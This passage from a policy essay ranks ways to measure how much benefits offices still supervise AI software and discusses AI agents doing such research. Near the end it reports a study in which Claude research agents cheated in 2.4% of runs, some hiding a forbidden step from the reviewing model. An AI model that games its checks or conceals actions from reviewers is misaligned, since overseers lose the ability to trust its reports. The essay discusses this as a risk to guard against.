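| 2 | Agreed measure, tested in several offices | $2 million to $3 million | Two to four years | Yes | Writing mandates and audit standards |
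| 3 | Fellowships and a course | About $2 million a year for 20 people | One to two years | Yes | Staffing agencies and consultancies |
| 4 | Model impact statement | Under $500,000 to draft | Months to draft, perhaps years to pass | Only the drafting and voluntary use | Getting a mandate |
| 5 | Data intermediary | Several million dollars a year | Two to four years | Yes, if AI companies agree | Getting data about many institutions |

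The pilot comes before the agreed measure because it gives experts results to discuss. Without those results, they could easily spend two years defining influence. Figures from one office would let them ask why officials missed 140 errors and whether another office would do better.

The client should pay something, even if a foundation covers most of the cost. An office that has spent $50,000 of its own budget is more likely to open its files and act on what it learns. States that face penalties for payment errors have a reason to pay, because an official who catches the software's mistakes also keeps the error rate down. Alexander Langmuir cited the threat of germ warfare to get epidemiologists for everyday outbreaks, and field-builders could cite the penalties in a similar way. For a pilot in a firm, a German works council might be a better client.

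Fellowships are short of teachers. MATS, an AI safety fellowship, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to its *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. If fewer than ten economists take gradual disempowerment seriously, the same ratio would allow about a dozen fellows in economics. Teaching material is also thin. *Gradual disempowerment summary* (Chakravorty and Erwan, 2025), written for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, explains the argument but doesn't teach students to measure anything. The pilot's files would supply exercises with known answers. A short course could then teach auditors and professors of public administration, who already have jobs, as Henry Manne's courses taught law professors.

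A model impact statement would take little work to write, and the history of environmental law suggests what to include. The statement should cover a ministry's whole automation plan instead of a single project, and should include a baseline from before the software arrived. It should also make a forecast that someone must check, for example that in three years officials will still decide 80% of planted files correctly without help, and give outsiders a way to challenge a poor forecast. A city could require the statement in its purchasing rules before any legislature votes on it. Without a tested measure, though, the requirement would demand forecasts that nobody knows how to make, as early environmental impact statements did.

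The data intermediary comes last because AI companies would have to agree to it and because keeping their records secure would be expensive. It would be very valuable later, since an AI company can see thousands of institutions at once. But the records most relevant to a single benefits office belong to that office, which can share them whether or not an AI company takes part. Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers left out business customers.

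### If AI does the research

This ranking assumes that people do most of the work, but AI agents can now do some kinds of research at much lower cost. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five Claude agents had up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten faults in a small AI model, such as deception or a tendency to agree with users. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them and saw their scores. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the AI's method closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human ideas.

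The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents were still much cheaper, at about $4 an hour each to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day, though this excludes the hardware for training models. In an earlier experiment by Anthropic, the cost including training was $22 an hour.

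The agents could improve so quickly because people had already built tests for each fault. Chen and colleagues describe a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Nobody has built such tests for an institution's responsiveness, so agents would have no score to improve, however many worked on it.

So far, AI judges research too poorly to be relied on to decide what to measure. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. With so few pairs, each model's score could be wrong by about ten percentage points. Baig and colleagues think future models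 could close the gap, but greater general ability may not be enough. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, yet they scored near chance on *TASTE*.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in four other areas of research. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on papers available in 2025. The proposals covered many of the tasks and methods in papers that people published in 2026, but rarely matched their concrete approaches. Expert reviewers thought the AI proposals fell furthest behind human papers in their chance of success.

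The researchers in the TASTE study also found the proposals hard to judge. They agreed only 53% of the time before discussing them, and 68% after discussing them and dropping judgements they were unsure of. A field with hardly any experienced researchers can't build a test like TASTE, so for now it has no good way to tell whether an AI's ideas about measuring influence are sound.

Cheap research labour therefore strengthens the case for putting the pilot first. AI agents could write the planted files, check them against the benefit rules and analyse the results overnight, but they could not give themselves permission to enter the office or make its head act on the findings. Fellowships should rank below the model impact statement, because a field will need fewer people to run analyses. The remaining fellowships should go to people, such as former caseworkers, who know how an office works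 and can judge which errors are serious.

AI could also help with forecasts, which environmental agencies seldom checked. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he and several colleagues, including Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, were training a language model only on text from before 1930. They could ask it to predict the headlines of 1940 and check its answers immediately. If a way of prompting this model worked, they could use it on a current model to predict the 2030s. They might not have to wait ten years to learn which forecasting methods are reliable, although a method that predicted the 1940s well could still fail in a society that AI had changed.

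### The wrong measure, the wrong funder and too little time

Early funding can make a bad measure permanent. The error rate in food aid counts overpayments and underpayments, and states will soon pay heavily for both. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* reports that one in three applicants is turned away for failing to complete the process rather than for being ineligible. The error rate doesn't count eligible families who give up on the paperwork. A state could therefore lower its rate by demanding more documents, and some of the people who most need food would get no aid.

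The pilot's measures are open to the same abuse. Officials could learn to recognise planted files, or a supplier could tune its software to follow new rules quickly while neglecting everything else. Using several measures gives some protection. Chen and colleagues found that when agents trained a model to do well on a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, but it did when they trained on three to five tests together. Offices differ greatly from small language models, but people who know which number matters also tend to neglect the rest. The examiner should replace the planted files often, publish the raw counts and let the measure lapse after a few years unless offices still find it useful.

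A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* pointed out that planted cases mostly reveal the failures examiners expect and miss the incentives that make supervision fail. Adding more files would not solve this. An official may spot an error but say nothing for fear of blame, or report it to a manager who takes months to respond. The pilot should therefore also follow some real complaints until the applicant receives the money, which would be slow and expensive but closer to what the public cares about.

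Anthropic's $200 million research fund could pay for more than 100 pilots like this one for three years each, but an AI company would have a conflict of interest in funding research on whether offices should trust AI. A large programme could reduce this conflict with an independent board and matching public money, as at the Health Effects Institute. A first pilot is small enough to run without any money from its AI supplier.

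Using AI agents as researchers makes the field depend on the same companies in another way. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude agents did the research and another copy of Claude checked their code for cheating. The checks found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including some in which agents hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. A pilot study of an office's use of Claude should at least have people, or a competitor's model, repeat the main calculations.

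Foundations can also do harm without any commercial interest. *Field Building for Population-Level Change* (Farnham, Nothmann and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 35 efforts at social change, such as tobacco control and bail reform, and found that a few funders and prominent figures often kept control and left out people closer to the problem. In a benefits office, applicants would probably notice failures that neither an economist nor a supplier would think to plant in a file. The pilot should pay some of them to help write the files.

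The hardest objection to answer is that AI may advance faster than institutions can be built. Farnham and colleagues found that successful efforts often needed at least a decade of funding, and that some were still in the earliest phase after several decades. Epidemiology and auction theory took about as long. If AI takes over most office work by the early 2030s, a field that matures in 2045 will be too late to influence how that happens.

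This is a good reason to prefer projects that would be useful even if no field forms. An office that learns its officials miss 70% of planted errors can change its screens that month, and a council can require faster updates in its next contract. Neither has to wait for a journal or a professorship. But a few well-run offices would do little about the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and if AI moves fast enough, field-builders may have no adequate response.

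Speed is another reason to start with offices that have not yet installed the software. Their experienced officials can still show how they decide cases unaided, and their records show how quickly they carry out a new rule. Once those officials have retired or lost practice, later studies will have no human standard to compare the software with.
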